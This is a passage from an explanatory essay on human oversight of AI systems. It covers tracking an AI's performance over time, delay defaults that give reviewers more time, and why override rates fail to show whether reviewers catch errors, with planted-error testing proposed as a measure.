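A second person can also track how the system performs over many cases. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs. Most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI had become useless. A hospital could have found out by testing the AI every morning on the same 20 recordings with known diagnoses. An AI that is right 96% of the time would almost never get only 12 of the 20 right, so after such a score a technician could have turned it off before a doctor relied on it. This check needs no quick decisions, but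 it misses errors that affect only one unusual patient.

### A default that buys time

The most direct way to reduce time pressure is to give the reviewer more time. This requires a default that does little harm while the reviewer looks for other evidence.

In the factory with 990 false fire alerts and 10 real ones a year, the system could sound the evacuation alarm immediately and hold back the sprinklers for two minutes while the guard phones the floor, instead of flooding it after ten seconds. If the call exposes nine in ten false alerts, it prevents 891 needless floods a year. But the ten real fires could burn for up to two minutes longer, and workers would walk outside 990 times a year for nothing. After a few months they might stop leaving. A shorter delay, or a temperature sensor that releases the sprinklers early, would reduce the extra burning time, and better software would reduce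 the false alarms.

This argument is based on invented figures, not a trial, but real institutions use the same idea. If Dvorkin is right, the Soviet leadership waited for radar confirmation by default, which gave an error like the one in 1983 time to become obvious.

Delay gives reviewers more time and changes how the choice is framed, since it adds an option between acting and doing nothing. The extra time helps little if reviewers spend it on the same evidence, as Detroit police did for ten months in the Williams case. Some situations also have no safe default. A Patriot crew that waits for more information may die if the missile is real, so any improvement has to come before the alert.

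### Measuring whether a check works

Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers override, because the number is easy to collect. It depends on three things:

override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × c

Here e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, s is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and c is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. Very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate. The three reviewers in the table each override 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2%.

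| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| C | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |

Reviewer A overrides every wrong output and no correct ones. Reviewer B overrides at random and almost doubles the number of wrong decisions. Reviewer C never overrides a correct output but misses nine errors in ten. The override rate alone, whether low or high, therefore does not prove whether the check works or is symbolic.

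The organisation can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors, because the share each reviewer catches estimates s. It should also check a sample of ordinary overrides to estimate c, or it will reward people who reject everything. Where planting errors would be dangerous or unethical, it can wait for a real fault, then recalculate the outputs and see how staff responded to the wrong ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

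Planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A guard who spots an obvious test picture of an empty room may still accept a false alarm caused by steam at dusk. Reviewers should also see planted errors at normal working speed, with the usual number of cases waiting and the system's conclusion on the screen. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors in a quiet training room may catch far fewer at the end of a shift.

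Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for the results. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Their participants never met both standards in the same block. In the first block, they were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%, so their involvement made the results worse. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than if they had kept their own first answers.

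Small tests can mislead. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. An organisation can pool many reviewers' results to judge the arrangement as a whole, but it needs far more than two planted errors per reviewer to tell which ones are struggling.
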